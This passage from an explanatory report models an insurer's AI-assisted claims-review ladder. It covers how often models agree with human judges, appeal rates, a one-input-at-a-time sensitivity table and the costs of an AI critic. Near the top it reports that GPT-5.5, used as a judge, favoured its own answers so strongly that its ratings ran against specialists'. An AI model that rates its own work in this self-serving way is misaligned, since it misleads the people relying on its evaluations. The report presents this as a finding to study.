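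Models judge better when they have a clear standard to check against. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether an AI agent had completed parts of healthcare administrative tasks, and it agreed with human reviewers 93.3% of the time, as often as the reviewers agreed with each other. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a smaller model that could see the reference answers judged 92.7% of 300 answers correctly. Without a clear standard, models can do much worse. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists and language models compared the same AI answers to clinicians' questions. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its ratings correlated negatively with the specialists' on average.

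### How many errors people challenge

The assumption that people challenge 70% of errors has the least evidence behind it. In the example, the model reverses 52% of challenged decisions, which is within the range of real overturn rates. The 2026 KFF analysis found that American health insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% in the plans it studied on the federal insurance marketplace. But these rates cover only challenged decisions, so they don't show what share of errors people challenge.

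The number of appeals is slightly more informative. Patients and their doctors appealed only 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, according to KFF. They could have challenged 70% of the wrong denials only if no more than about 16% of all denials were wrong. For ordinary claimants, 70% is probably too high.

The share of right decisions that people challenge is also hard to predict. When the United States created its arbitration system for medical payment disputes, officials expected about 17,000 cases a year. According to *The No Surprises Act IDR Process*, from CHIR, a health policy centre at Georgetown University, parties filed about 2.6 million in 2025. Many of those cases may have been sound, but the total was about 150 times the forecast.

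### Changing one input at a time

The next table changes one assumption in each row and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Wrong decisions left | Review cost a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,006 | $38,400 |
| Challengers flag 30% of errors | 2,175 | $27,000 |
| Challengers flag 90% of errors | 422 | $44,100 |
| The model is right 75% of the time | 1,150 | $65,700 |
| Adjusters are right 85% of the time | 1,057 | $38,400 |
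| Adjusters are always right | 981 | $38,400 |
| Losers appeal 40% of the model's wrong rulings | 1,160 | $28,700 |
| Losers appeal half of the model's correct rulings | 1,088 | $136,600 |
| Challengers dispute 20% of right decisions | 1,464 | $204,300 |
| The AI system is wrong 20% of the time | 6,410 (of 20,000) | $148,200 |

For a given initial error rate, the number of errors left depends most on the share of errors that challengers flag. Changing that share by one percentage point changes the number left by about 29, compared with 10 for the model's accuracy and 5 for the adjusters'. Perfect reviewers at both levels would remove only 106 of the 1,006 remaining errors, because nobody challenged the other 900.

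Junk challenges mainly add work. If challengers dispute 20% of correct decisions, the adjusters' caseload rises from 505 to about 2,690 a month. At 42 minutes per case, their monthly work rises from about 350 hours to nearly 1,900. An insurer that couldn't hire quickly enough would have a growing backlog, which the table doesn't include.

Chohlas-Wood's simulation showed a similar pattern. It estimated how many of 27 American states and districts could reduce their payment errors enough to avoid a federal penalty. When people checked only the problems an AI system had flagged, 19 could do so under the main assumptions. That number ranged from 14 to 27 depending on which kinds of error the AI system could detect, which affected the result more than any other change in the simulation. Income that an applicant never reported, for example, may leave no trace in the file. Like the figures for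 the insurer's ladder, these were calculated from assumptions, not measured in a trial.

Shared blind spots affect several inputs at once, so changing one input at a time can understate their danger. Suppose AI challengers flag only 30% of errors, the reviewing model recognises only half of those, and the challengers appeal only 30% of the errors it upholds. With the other assumptions unchanged, the ladder removes only 526 errors and leaves about 2,474 wrong decisions, even with adjusters who are right 95% of the time.

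The insurer should therefore measure the flagging rate before paying for better reviewers. It can do this by having careful auditors check a random sample of 1,000 unchallenged decisions. They would find about 9 errors if challengers flag 70% of all errors, and about 22 if challengers flag 30%.

It can also calculate how much a better challenger is worth. Raising the flagging rate from 70% to 80% would remove 292 more errors, worth about $117,000 a month, and add less than $3,000 in review costs. An AI critic using GPT-6.2 Sol could read every file for about $0.50 each, or $50,000 a month, which leaves a gain of about $64,000. But the critic would also dispute some correct decisions. Each additional percentage point of correct decisions it disputes would cost about $19,400 in reviews and new errors, so the gain would disappear at about 3.3 points, or nearly 11 false challenges for every additional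 error it flags.
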